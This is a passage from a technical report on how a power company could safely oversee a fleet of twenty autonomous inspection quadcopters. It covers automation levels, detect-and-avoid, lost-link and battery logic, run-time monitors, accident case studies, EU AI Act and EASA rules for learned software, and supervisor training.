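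| 4, by exception | Responds when the machine raises an alert | Quadcopter descends; supervisor looks only if something goes wrong |
| 5, full | Sets the plan beforehand and cannot step in | Quadcopter descends; nobody can change the manoeuvre |

The levels apply to individual functions. JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) warns that assigning one level to a whole system oversimplifies it, and that some functions, such as being responsible for the safety of an operation, may never be fully autonomous. Each function's level also holds only within stated conditions, called the operational design domain. A quadcopter might avoid traffic at level 4 in daylight but have no approved way to do so in fog.

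Level 3 is the level to avoid in a 1:20 service because it requires continuous monitoring, which one person can't give to twenty aircraft. An application that puts traffic avoidance at level 3 sounds cautious because a person is meant to be watching, but that safeguard will usually be absent.

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) makes a similar distinction with four categories. "Supervised" automation needs a pilot who monitors it and can take over. "Alternative" automation needs no monitoring while it runs, although the pilot can still do the task. With "autonomous" automation, the pilot cannot do the task, so the automation must respond properly in every possible operating condition. If Part 108 removes manual steering, recovering from a gust would be "autonomous", and the quadcopter's maker would have to meet that standard.

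The power company's record might look like this:

| Function | Level | Time available | What the supervisor still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep clear of crewed aircraft | 4 | Seconds | Decides when to resume |
| Fly home after losing the link | 5 | No order can arrive | Warns others; checks that the dock is free |
| Turn back for wind or low battery | 4 | Minutes | Chooses another landing place if the dock is out of reach |
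| Stay inside the approved area | 4 | Seconds | Finds out why the aircraft left its route |
| Keep clear of the company's other drones | 4 | Seconds | Changes the plan that brought them together |
| Take a closer picture of an insulator | 2 | No deadline except the battery | Approves the move |

The company could also use a guide from the standards body ASTM, updated in July 2026, to check whether each person or machine in its table has authority that matches its assigned responsibilities. For example, a supervisor who must answer for every helicopter encounter but has no time to influence one lacks the matching authority.

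### Other aircraft, and who gives way

The usual automatic descent fails if the quadcopter doesn't detect the helicopter, or if the lower altitude is also unsafe. A helicopter inspecting the line may be flying at pylon height, so a quadcopter near it should descend all the way to the ground.

By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight, most of which rely on receiving ADS-B signals from other aircraft, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). Drone companies told the office that ADS-B works a few miles out and also gives the other aircraft's speed. But hills block the signal at low altitude, and some gliders, crop dusters and helicopters don't broadcast it. The law also lets some police and military flights switch their transmitters off.

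Every sensor that can find such aircraft has weaknesses. Cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds, microphones pick up wind and road traffic, and ground radar can have a short range and is hard to move. Pilots' groups favor combining ADS-B with one of these sensors, but a drone company objected that extra equipment makes the drone heavier and a collision worse. That objection is much weaker if the sensors stay on the ground. The power company's docks are twenty fixed sites that already have electricity, and microphones work best in quiet, remote places, so the company could test microphones there. Anyone citing another operator's waiver should check what happens after detection, because the GAO found that many systems rely on a person to avoid the other aircraft.

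Part 107 currently requires small drones to give way to all other aircraft. Under the proposed Part 108, they would still give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position, by ADS-B or a simpler "electronic conspicuity" device. According to AOPA, they would have right of way over aircraft that don't broadcast, except in certain controlled airspace and near aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports. Supporters can argue that this gives pilots a reason to carry a transmitter, which is the most reliable way for a drone to detect them. AOPA objects that a drone could fly beyond visual line of sight with no means of detecting the aircraft it has priority over.

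An advisory committee recommended in 2022 that aircraft without transmitters should yield to drones. The FAA told the GAO that this did not account for the limitations of low-flying aircraft without the equipment, or for police and defence flights with theirs off. The FAA's own proposal has much the same problem. Its answer is a cheap portable transmitter, but FAA officials said portable devices lack approval for general use. In government tests in 2024, the device's position in the cockpit, its orientation and the aircraft's construction could each weaken the signal, and the losses could multiply. A pilot could switch one on, expect drones to give way, and still be undetectable from one side.

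The FAA wants all airspace users to share their positions electronically. That needs two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, which ADS-B doesn't provide. The GAO's main criticism was that the FAA had not said who would develop what, or by when. It recommended that the FAA set roles and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed. An integrated plan is due by May 2027, and the FAA expects the first systems in about 2035, so the power company shouldn't expect a common solution during the life of its first quadcopters.

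The company should program its quadcopters to yield to every aircraft they detect, even if the final rule gives the quadcopters priority. Priority would help decide who was at fault after a collision with a crop-spraying aircraft, but the collision could still kill the pilot.

### Lost links, wind and weak batteries

The company has to decide how long the command link must be lost before a quadcopter starts following its stored instructions. If the quadcopter turns back after two seconds, every small gap in mobile coverage ends an inspection. If it waits two minutes at 10 metres per second, it flies 1.2 kilometres with nobody able to stop it. A delay based on the known coverage of each stretch would suit the line better than a single delay for the whole fleet.

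The return can fail too. A straight path home may cross a neighbour's stretch or a hill, and a climb to a preset "safe" height may take the quadcopter towards a helicopter. It's safer to go back along the inspected route, which was clear a few minutes earlier. Jamming could block satellite positioning as well as the link. Without its position, the quadcopter can't fly home, so it needs a way to land using cameras or other sensors. Simple stored instructions also make it easier for the supervisor to tell other traffic where the aircraft will go.

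For wind and low battery, the usual response is to return early, often when the charge falls to a fixed percentage. A fixed percentage ignores the wind. Take a quadcopter that flies at 15 metres per second and is 3 kilometres from its dock:

calm air: 3,000 ÷ 15 = 200 seconds

headwind of 10 metres per second: 3,000 ÷ (15 − 10) = 600 seconds

The return takes three times as long, so a threshold chosen on calm days would leave the quadcopter short of home. The software should continuously recalculate the return time from the wind the quadcopter is meeting, and turn back while there is still a margin. A forecast error also matters less if the quadcopter flies out against the wind and home with it.

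Sometimes the quadcopter can't reach its dock, or the dock's lid has jammed. Amazon's delivery drones have an automatic contingency landing for such cases, which the company tests with fog and obstructed landing zones, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The power company could choose emergency fields in advance, which is simpler than having the quadcopter search for one, but somebody has to keep the list current because a field that was empty when chosen may later have cattle in it.

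### Staying in the area and out of each other's way

A geofence is a boundary stored in the software. The quadcopter turns back at an inner line and ends the flight at an outer one. Many operators would meet the SORA's containment requirement this way. The common weakness is that the fence and the autopilot use the same position signal. If that signal is wrong by 200 metres, the quadcopter may be over a road while both show it inside its area. A second source of position, even a crude one, would catch errors of that size.

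When two of the company's own drones must share airspace, automatic avoidance can leave them repeatedly swerving and returning without getting past each other. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, found such cases in simulated encounters between drones. Whether it happened depended on the geometry of the encounter and on how the simulated pilots behaved. A fixed priority can break the cycle by having the quadcopter with the higher number hold until the other has passed.

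A drone can hit one obstacle while avoiding another. On 21 February 2025, an Amazon drone on a test flight in Oregon descended to avoid a second drone and struck a cart, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025). The NTSB attributed the collision to the drone system's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, but it also listed the pilot's control of the aircraft among its findings. A company that automates avoidance shouldn't assume that investigators will stop examining the pilot's actions.

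### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Much of this software is too complicated to test in every situation, but run-time assurance offers a way to use it. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a much simpler monitor checks whether it is about to break a safety limit. If so, the monitor switches control to a basic backup that does one safe thing, such as braking to a hover. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, which is far easier than proving that the complex controller works. ASTM's standard practice for run-time assurance is F3269, and JARUS sees the method as one way to let operators use less mature technology safely.

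For example, suppose software chooses the quadcopter's path around a pylon to get the best pictures, and must never touch the wires. The monitor needs only the distance to the wires and the speed towards them. It takes over when that distance falls to:

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + margin

An aircraft flying at 8 metres per second travels 4 metres during a half-second reaction time and another 8 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared. With a 3-metre margin, it needs 15 metres to stop. The monitor doesn't need to evaluate how good the chosen path was. If the margin is too large, the monitor will keep interrupting good inspections, and staff will want to switch it off.

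A backup action can be wrong for the conditions, as hovering was in the wind at Docklands. Monitors can also conflict, for example when one triggers a descent to avoid a helicopter while another triggers a climb to avoid a tree. The company has to rank the monitors in advance and test them in combination.

The method also depends on accurate data. In March 2026, a Pyka Pelican Cargo drone on a test flight in West Virginia hit a tree while descending to land, because the mission plan contained the wrong obstacle height. A monitor using the same figure would have allowed the descent. The NTSB (2026) noted that the drone had no lidar (laser ranging) or similar sensor that could have detected the tree and triggered an abort.

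### One cause, many aircraft

It's tempting to treat twenty quadcopters as twenty independent chances of failure. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its link in an hour of flight. If the failures were independent, the chance of all twenty failing in the same hour would be:

(1/1,000)²⁰ = 1 in 10⁶⁰

That will never happen, but if one in ten of those failures is a network outage that hits every aircraft, the chance of such an outage is 1 in 10,000 an hour. A company whose fleet flies 1,000 hours a year should expect one about every ten years. The share of failures with a common cause matters more than the reliability of each link, and is harder to measure because a company may fly for years before its first outage.

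A second mobile network reduces that share, provided the two networks use different masts. Operators can try each software update on one quadcopter for a week before installing it on the rest. Storms and wrong map data still affect the whole fleet. The quadcopters then have to land without help, because one supervisor could direct only 13 of them in time.

A data error caused a serious injury at a drone show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. Sky Elements planned to fly 500 drones weighing about 2.2 pounds (1 kg) each. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones would not accept the launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi, and all 500 appeared on the network about five minutes before showtime. The crew restarted the whole fleet, removed two drones that still had faults, saw green for the rest and began the countdown.

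The drones did not rise in even layers. The crew had never sent them the file with the final flight paths. The whole show was also rotated by 7 degrees, which moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. As the drones moved to their first formation, some collided and fell, and one flew towards the audience. A drone struck a child in the face and chest. The rotation had put the geofence too close to the crowd, and someone had set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1. Every drone followed this geofence, although nobody had intended to reduce the safety area.

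The pilot let the show continue, judging this safest for the audience given the steps needed to pause it, the recovery of airborne drones and their planned paths. The remaining drones finished the show and landed normally, which supports the decision but can't show what would have happened if the pilot had paused the show.

Sky Elements proposed more time on site, a senior pilot on call to verify each step, and more training. These measures are sensible, but they still rely on a person to find the missing file, which software can do better. Each drone could report a short code calculated from its flight file, and the control station could block the launch if any code differed from the approved one. The power company needs the same check for routes, fences and emergency landing places. This check wouldn't catch a file that was wrong from the beginning, so someone should also compare the plotted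 routes with the real ground before approving them.

### The second drone in Arizona

The two Amazon drones that hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025 also shared a cause, but the collisions were nine minutes apart. Both drones were delivering from the same site, on routes planned at about 200 feet (61 metres). The times come from the NTSB's factual reports on the first drone (NTSB (2025)) and the second (NTSB (2025)).

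| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site 1.25 miles from Amazon's base |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane's crew raises it |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop, about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
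| 09:58:04 | It begins to drop from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, 160 feet east of the crane |

The crane reached about 197 feet, so the planned route barely cleared its tip. The crane operator felt the first impact, stopped work and was assessing the impact when the second drone hit. A battery fire followed, but nobody was hurt. The weather was clear and calm. Amazon scanned for obstacles in the morning and again around midday, and the crane went up soon after the morning scan. The NTSB's factual reports give no probable cause.

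A person could have stopped the second drone. It stayed at the base for 7 minutes and 22 seconds after the first one's data ended, then flew for 99 seconds before it began to fall. In the helicopter example, a person had 25 seconds to act.

A supervisor needs the right information as well as enough time. The NTSB doesn't report what Amazon's staff saw on their screens or when they understood that the first drone had crashed. Lost data can result from a radio fault, so a supervisor with many healthy aircraft may reasonably investigate before stopping them all. The crane operator knew the most but may have had no quick way to reach the control room. Printing a phone number on each drone would be a cheap precaution, provided someone answers calls immediately.

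Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume the day after (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). DroneDJ quotes the company as confident that neither the drones nor their supporting technology had an issue. Amazon also added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. These inspections make a first collision less likely, but they don't explain why a second drone took off towards the place where the first had disappeared.

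The power company can block that launch until a person approves it. If a quadcopter stops reporting in an area with good coverage and doesn't appear at its dock, the software should block launches towards its last position and hold any aircraft heading there. Most of these holds will be unnecessary, but delaying an inspection by a few minutes does little harm. If the holds happen several times a day, the company has a communications problem that it needs to fix anyway.

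### What a fleet-wide pause needs

When the cause of a loss is unknown, the hazard may extend beyond one place. A wrong file, for example, could affect every aircraft, so the supervisor may want to stop them all. Blocking launches is easy because a quadcopter in a closed dock can't hit anything. Stopping aircraft in flight is safe only if the company has prepared for it.

A quadcopter that halts instantly could end up above a road or, in gusty wind, a metre from a wire. Each route should therefore include frequent holding points away from roads and wires, and the pause command should send the quadcopter to the nearest one. Aircraft on crossing paths need to fly at different heights. The light show in Orlando had 498 drones flying close together on paths designed for continuous movement, which helps explain why its pilot had no good way to pause them.

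The pause also needs a time limit for each aircraft:

longest hold = flight time left − time to reach the dock − reserve

A quadcopter that has 11 minutes of flight left, is 5 minutes from its dock and must keep a 3-minute reserve can hold for 3 minutes. It should then fly home by itself unless the supervisor has ruled out that route. Otherwise, if a supervisor pauses the fleet and spends ten minutes looking for the cause of a problem, the aircraft will come down before they reach the dock. Traffic avoidance must stay on throughout, because a helicopter may well arrive while the aircraft are hovering.

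A pause command can't reach an aircraft whose link is down. One answer is to give each quadcopter permission to fly that expires unless the station renews it every few seconds, but a network outage then pauses the whole fleet. That is acceptable if an aircraft that loses its link would also hold for the permitted time and then go home. Using one routine for both cases gives the company less to test.

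Restarting needs more care than stopping, because the original hazard may still be there. Before releasing any aircraft, the supervisor should record what caused the pause, or at least which causes the checks have ruled out. One quadcopter can then fly a short route away from people while the others wait in their docks. Before relying on this procedure, the company should test the pause with all twenty in the air on a windy day, and count how many reach their holding points and how many get home.

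## Meeting the extra rules when the aircraft use machine learning

An engineer can read the code that sends a quadcopter home on a low battery and work out what it will do at any charge and in any wind, but nobody can do this for software that learned its behaviour from examples, such as photographs of safe landing fields. The power company might use this kind of machine learning to find cracked insulators, spot wires, choose landing places or turn typed instructions into routes. In Europe, a law on artificial intelligence (AI) covers some of these uses directly and others through aviation rules that are still unfinished.

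### Why learned software is harder to oversee

Designers of ordinary software write down what each part must do and test it against that description. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that learned behaviour is difficult to describe fully in this way because it depends on the training data. Software that learns to recognise a safe field only from photographs people labelled safe or unsafe may have picked up on something other than what they had in mind. Grosvenor and colleagues note that a vision system trained on summer pictures can behave differently once the leaves change colour.

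The supervisor can't rely on the software to flag an unfamiliar scene. Learned software often gives a confidence score with each answer, but research cited by Grosvenor and colleagues found that these scores become less reliable when conditions differ from the training data. An alert that appears only at low confidence could therefore stay off in an unfamiliar scene, when the supervisor needs it.

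Aircraft running the same software also make the same mistakes, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't reveal. Suppose the landing software is right 99 per cent of the time over a year. If its errors are random, a storm that sends all twenty quadcopters looking for a field will produce an average of 0.2 bad choices. But the software could have the same accuracy if it were wrong about nearly every field on the three or four days a year when there is snow. All twenty quadcopters would then choose badly at the same time.

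The usual defence is a second component of a different design. Two detectors from different suppliers may still make the same mistakes if both were trained on similar summer photographs, so a laser that measures whether the ground is flat would be a better check than another camera system.

### How the EU AI Act reaches a drone

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), these include AI that is a safety component of a regulated product that an independent body must assess. A component counts if it is meant to prevent harm to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the purpose test but kept the failure test. Route-planning software meant only to save battery would still count if an error could steer a quadcopter into the wires.

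The Act exempts drones from most of its direct duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the aviation regulation, 2018/1139, in Section B of the Act's product laws, as far as it concerns the design, production and sale of drones and their remote-control equipment. Under the amended Article 2(2), only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and most of the Act's closing articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products.

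The high-risk requirements are supposed to reach drones through aviation law instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108* shows that the AI Act adds a clause to Articles 57 and 58 of the aviation regulation, which give the European Commission its powers to make drone rules. When the Commission makes rules about AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements on subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, but it binds the Commission, so the power company has nothing new to do until the drone rules change.

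The clause covers every AI safety component, whether or not the product needs an independent assessment. At SAIL III, the authority may accept the designer's own statement about the quadcopter, so the landing software may not be high-risk under Article 6(1). Future drone rules could still apply the same requirements to it.

The most important of these requirements for a supervisor is Article 14, on human oversight. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

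A 1:20 service would have trouble meeting parts of Article 14. The stop control must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", and what counts as safe for a flying quadcopter depends on the wind, the battery and what is below it. The person must also be able to "duly monitor" the system, which is hard with twenty aircraft. A regulator could accept monitoring by alerts, since the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". It sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two must normally verify a match.

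### Where the Act may still apply directly

A drone is also radio equipment, and the EU's radio equipment directive is in Section A of the list, where the high-risk duties apply in full. Inside Privacy's *When is a safety component of radio equipment a high-risk AI system*, a law-firm analysis from before the July amendment, warns that this could affect drones that use AI for obstacle avoidance and emergency landing. That is unlikely by the analysis's own reasoning, because the directive can require an independent assessment for network protection, privacy, fraud and access to emergency services, but not for protecting people from injury.

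AI that guards the command link against intruders is more likely to be classed as high-risk. Manufacturers can avoid the independent assessment by following published standards in full, but lawyers disagree about whether doing so also takes the AI out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say it does not.

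The Act could also apply to the company because of the power line. The European Commission treats AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk, and the exception for aviation products does not cover this category. *When Commercial Drones Go to Work* (Aholainen and Hård af Segerstad, 2026) notes that drones used as safety components in critical infrastructure may still be high-risk.

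The software that looks for cracked insulators might therefore qualify. In their chapter on products, the draft guidelines count detecting worn parts as a safety function if the failure of those parts could hurt people, and a broken insulator can drop a live wire. But the software doesn't control the grid, and the Act exempts AI that poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The company could claim that exemption if its staff examine every photograph. Its case would be much weaker if they saw only the photographs the software flagged, because nobody would look for the cracks it missed.

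| Learned software | How the Act may reach it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance or choice of landing field | Through future drone rules | Commission's duty since 27 July 2026; no date for the company |
| Protection of the command link from intruders | Possibly directly, as part of radio equipment | 2 August 2028 |
| Detection of cracked insulators | Possibly directly, as a safety component in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |

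A detector already in service on 2 December 2027 would be exempt from the new duties unless its design changed significantly afterwards. Retraining it for a new type of insulator might count as such a change, so the company should ask its supplier before relying on the exemption.

The liability rules change sooner. Aholainen and Hård af Segerstad write that revised EU rules treat software and AI as products from 9 December 2026. If an AI navigation error causes a crash, the manufacturer or software developer could be liable without proof of fault. The rules cover only products that go on the market or into service on or after that date, so the company should check which version of the quadcopter it is buying.

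### EASA's levels and its unfinished rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), they prepare for AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming. The specifications are generic, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add them to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA still described the first as a proposal and didn't mention a second. The power company therefore has no finished specification to design to, but EASA's guidance gives a fair idea of what an authority might ask.

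That guidance sorts AI into four levels by the relationship between the system and its user. These levels are separate from the JARUS levels, which cover automation of any kind. The table adds a power line example for each AI level.

| EASA level | What the AI does | What authority the person has | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | All decisions | Sorts photographs by tower |
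| 1, assistance | Supports the person's analysis or decision | Makes the decision | Flags a possible crack; supervisor orders a closer picture |
| 2, cooperation or teaming | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Oversees and can override | Moves closer unless the supervisor stops it |
| 3, advanced automation | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | Little or none during the action | Chooses a landing field after the link fails |

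EASA wants explanations to suit the situation. At Level 1, the supervisor mainly needs to see the photograph that prompted the flag. At Level 2, the screen should show what the aircraft is about to do and how long the supervisor has to stop it. At Level 3, an explanation usually comes too late to change the flight, but engineers will need it afterwards, so the quadcopter should record which fields it considered and why it rejected them.

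The power company's service would span Levels 1 to 3. When one quadcopter moves closer to an insulator under supervision, the function is clearly Level 2. With twenty, the move may be over before the supervisor looks, so the function is Level 3, whatever level the application lists. EASA similarly writes that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The company can have the aircraft wait for approval, which brings the function down to Level 1, or show that the move is safe with nobody watching.

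Guidance for Level 3 is still provisional. EASA (2026) first covered it in a draft concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. During a Level 3 operation, the person may be "remotely present, or not present". An unofficial summary, mefby's *EASA AI Concept Paper*, describes these as separate sub-levels, one in which a remote person can step in when alerted and one in which no human is involved.

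The easiest approach is to keep learned software out of Level 3. If the link is lost, ordinary code can choose a landing field from an approved list, while the learned software is allowed only to reject fields, for example because it detects cattle. The code also needs a last resort in case the learned software rejects every field, as it might in snow.

For the insulator detector and any other learned functions that remain, EASA's questions for applicants suggest this preparation:

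- State the conditions in which the function works, such as daylight and a particular type of insulator, and switch it off outside them.
- Collect training photographs from every season, and keep some towers out of the training set for testing.
- Test frost, low sun and a dirty lens as well as ordinary days.
- Check that the supervisor can reject a false report while all twenty aircraft are flying.
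- Count the flags per thousand photographs each week. A sudden rise or fall across the whole fleet suggests that the scenery or the cameras have changed.
- Treat each retrained version as new software. A one-week trial in July won't show how it behaves in January.

EASA also proposes that AI tools may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies all their output. Suppose the fleet takes 2,000 photographs a day and a person needs five seconds for each:

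2,000 × 5 seconds = 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes

A colleague away from the control desk could look at all the photographs, and the company would learn how many cracks the software misses. Looking only at the flagged photographs would save most of that time, but the company would then rely on the software and would probably have to qualify it.

### The FAA's approach

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act for the FAA to write into aviation rules. A learned landing function that nobody could override would still fall into the FAA's "autonomous" category. The requirement to respond properly in all conditions is very hard to meet with software whose behaviour nobody can fully describe.

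Grosvenor and colleagues find the same pattern in FAA and EASA guidance: an independent monitor checks the learned component, hard limits constrain it, and a human stays on the loop. This is run-time assurance applied to learned software. Their summary overstates the finding by saying that aviation guidance "requires" this pattern, since they acknowledge in the paper that their sources include roadmaps, concept papers and a proposed rule. They also work for a company that has built such a system.

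The FAA has been cautious with its own AI too. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the airspace management system the FAA introduced in September 2026 supports air traffic controllers, who remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. That resembles EASA's Level 1. The power company could use the same design in both jurisdictions. Learned software would make proposals, ordinary software would check them against fixed limits, and the supervisor could override them when there is time.

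### Commanding a group with a sentence

Learned software can also sit between the supervisor and the fleet. With UAV-SwarmAgent, the system by Sautenkov and colleagues that found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated searches, the operator only has to type a request such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". An AI model marks up to 15 points on an existing aerial map and shows them to the operator. Ordinary code divides the points among the drones, and a small model checks each drone's camera pictures.

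The choice of main model made little difference. The three models tested succeeded in 41, 44 and 42 of their 45 missions. In five of the 11 failures, the main model had marked no point near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the picture-checking model did not report it.

Extra drones helped less than one might expect. Average flight time fell from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 with five, because every drone had to fly out from the same base and back. The researchers fitted this formula for *N* drones:

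flight time = 332 + 174 ÷ *N* seconds

If the formula held beyond five drones, twenty would take about 341 seconds, only 26 seconds less than the formula gives for five. The power company largely avoids this problem by putting a dock on each stretch of line.

The simulation left out wind, batteries and obstacles. It had no human participants and used one fixed sentence for each type of incident, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the system would misread a supervisor who abbreviates, mistypes or words a request ambiguously.

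In an earlier prototype by Sautenkov and colleagues, the AI model wrote the dispatch code itself. One model silently rescaled the coordinates, which shifted every aircraft's route. A 4 per cent scaling error would move a point 1 kilometre from the map's origin by 40 metres, enough to put a quadcopter on the wrong side of the wires. The team now uses fixed code for that step.

Grosvenor and colleagues' GURU system gives the language model even less authority. The model translates the person's intent into a structured internal language. Planning agents set the course, action agents turn it into specific decisions, and navigation agents carry them out. A rules engine can block any consequential action that breaks a hard limit, and a validated method, such as a detect-and-avoid algorithm, confirms the rest. The person sets the goals, approves consequential actions and can override the system.

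The system has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft, but the paper's strongest evidence comes from other fields. In fluid-dynamics simulations of unfamiliar aircraft shapes, GURU's workflow raised the share of runs that reached a stable solution from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent across 100 cases. None of the headline results measures how well people supervised the system. Approvals could also become a bottleneck. If each of 200 aircraft needed two approvals an hour, at 45 seconds each, the work would occupy five people full-time.

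### Catching a misread instruction

Suppose the supervisor types "Redo the towers past the river, except 14", and the software plans routes to the towers on the wrong side of the river. The company's existing safeguards and the rules behind them would catch only some such errors.

| Safeguard or requirement | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| SORA containment, usually a geofence | A route that leaves the approved area | The wrong towers inside it |
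| Comparison of flight plans with other operators | A conflict with another operator's flight | A wrong route through empty airspace |
| Traffic avoidance and run-time monitors | An approaching aircraft or a wire | A safe flight to the wrong place |
| OSO 18 and 19, on human error | Some mistakes in what the supervisor enters | A correct instruction that the software misreads |
| OSO 20, on the interface | A confusing display of the plan | Wording that nobody tried in the evaluation |
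| OSO 8, on procedures | A misreading, if the procedures include a check for it | Any misreading, if they don't |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Output that the supervisor recognises as wrong | Everything for now, as it doesn't yet bind drone operators |

None of these requires anyone to compare the software's interpretation with what the supervisor meant. OSO 8 comes closest, because whoever validates the company's procedures could ask for such a check. In the United States, section 107.19 makes the remote pilot responsible for the result but doesn't help the pilot spot a misinterpretation.

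Before takeoff, the company should have the software restate each instruction in a fixed form, such as "Inspect towers 15 to 31, skip 14: 17 towers, 9 aircraft", and draw the routes on the map. Ordinary code should produce the restatement from the finished route files, because the language model that interpreted the instruction could repeat its mistake in a summary. Checking twenty routes at five seconds each would take 100 seconds, and supervisors would soon start skipping the check. It would be quicker if the software highlighted what has changed since the last approved plan.

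The drones must also fly the version that the supervisor approved. If the rescaling in the prototype happened after the operator saw the map, the operator would have approved correct points while the drones received wrong ones. The file check suggested after the Orlando accident would catch this, if the station calculates the code from the routes the supervisor approved. The company could also launch one quadcopter first and release the others once it reaches the right tower.

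Sautenkov and colleagues say a user study should first ask whether operators catch such errors, and at what workload. In an emergency, operators may have no time to check. If the software misread "bring everyone home except 7" as "bring 7 home", nineteen aircraft would stay out in the storm. Hold, return and land should therefore remain buttons with fixed meanings, and the language software should not be able to issue those commands. The supervisor could still type "everything north of the river" to select aircraft, see them highlighted on the map, then press the button.

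## Training the staff and proving that the oversight works

The case for having one person supervise 13 quadcopters, or 20 with a second trained person nearby, depends on assumed figures such as 45 seconds per decision. The power company has to train its staff, measure how they perform, and replace the assumed figures with the results. The training required by American and European rules would leave supervisors poorly prepared for an emergency that affects the whole fleet, so the company also needs its own drills. These drills can provide much of the evidence a regulator will want.

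### Five hours on the aircraft

Under the proposed Part 108, a flight coordinator would need five hours of experience with the make and model of drone, supervised by a qualified coordinator or an operations supervisor, according to Pilot Institute. To stay current, the coordinator would need at least five hours in every 12 calendar months. The company should count hours at the desk rather than adding up each quadcopter's flight time, because a trainee watching twenty quadcopters would otherwise reach five hours in 15 minutes.

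Even five hours at the desk would expose a trainee to very little trouble. At the rate industry experts gave ASSURE for delivery drones, the trainee would see about five unexpected events, and the aircraft would usually handle them without help. If a network outage hits the fleet once in 10,000 hours, as in the earlier example, only about one trainee in 2,000 would experience one.

Someone who works at the desk every week easily meets the yearly requirement, but it is too weak for the second person, who has to reach the desk within four minutes when a storm arrives. That person could work one five-hour shift in January, review photographs for the rest of the year, and still count as current when called to the desk in November.

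The FAA asked commenters whether five hours is enough. The Transportation Trades Department (TTD, 2025), a union federation, says it is too low. Airlines under Part 121 and smaller carriers under Part 135 require at least 25 hours of revenue flight with a check pilot. TTD also objects that the five hours could all come from training flights. Real shifts do matter, because they show whether a trainee can stay alert through a dull afternoon, but 25 uneventful hours would teach less about storms than one afternoon of simulated ones. TTD also suggests something like airline line checks, in which an examiner observes a pilot on an ordinary flight. These would probably help more than extra hours, because supervisors can pick up bad habits long after training.

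Pilot Institute gives the proposed duty limits as 14 hours a day and 50 a week, with 10 continuous hours of rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week. These limits guard against exhaustion, but they don't prevent inattention, which may have set in within an hour in the Wing trials. The company should therefore limit how long someone watches the screen without a break, perhaps to an hour. If two trained people take turns and the one away from the screen does other work in the next room, the company also has its second person nearby.

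The operator would decide most of what the training contains. The topics Nilsson lists include speed and altitude limits, equipment, and safe flight over people and in controlled airspace, but not handling several aircraft in trouble at once. Certificate holders would also need a training programme that the FAA accepts, and would undergo validation testing, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). The power company's twenty quadcopters could operate under a permit, so its supervisors might start work before anyone outside the company had examined their training.

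The company's first supervisors will probably be certificated remote pilots who worked for it under Part 107 waivers. The American Gas Association (2025) and seven other energy and chemical associations asked the FAA whether a Part 107 certificate would satisfy the general knowledge part of the new training. Counting the certificate toward that part seems reasonable, as long as nobody treats it as evidence that the holder can supervise a fleet.

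### Competence in Europe, and what both systems leave out

Article 8 of the EU drone regulation lists abilities that remote pilots in the "specific" category must have, including workload management, decision-making and, where it applies, handing over an aircraft. A pilot overseeing twenty aircraft needs all of these, but the regulation doesn't set a minimum number of training hours or specify how well the pilot must perform with that many aircraft.

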